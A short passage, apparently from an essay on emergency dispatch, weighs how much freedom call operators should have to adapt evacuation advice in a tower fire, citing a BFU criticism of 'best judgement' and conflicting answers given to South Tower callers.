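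It is less clear how much freedom each operator should have. The BFU's criticism of "best judgement" is a warning against letting everyone decide separately, and the opposite answers that South Tower callers got from one police desk show the risk. But an operator who must read the same words to a caller in smoke and a caller beside a clear staircase can't help either much. It would be reasonable to let operators adapt the advice to what a caller can see, but let only the commander change it for everyone.
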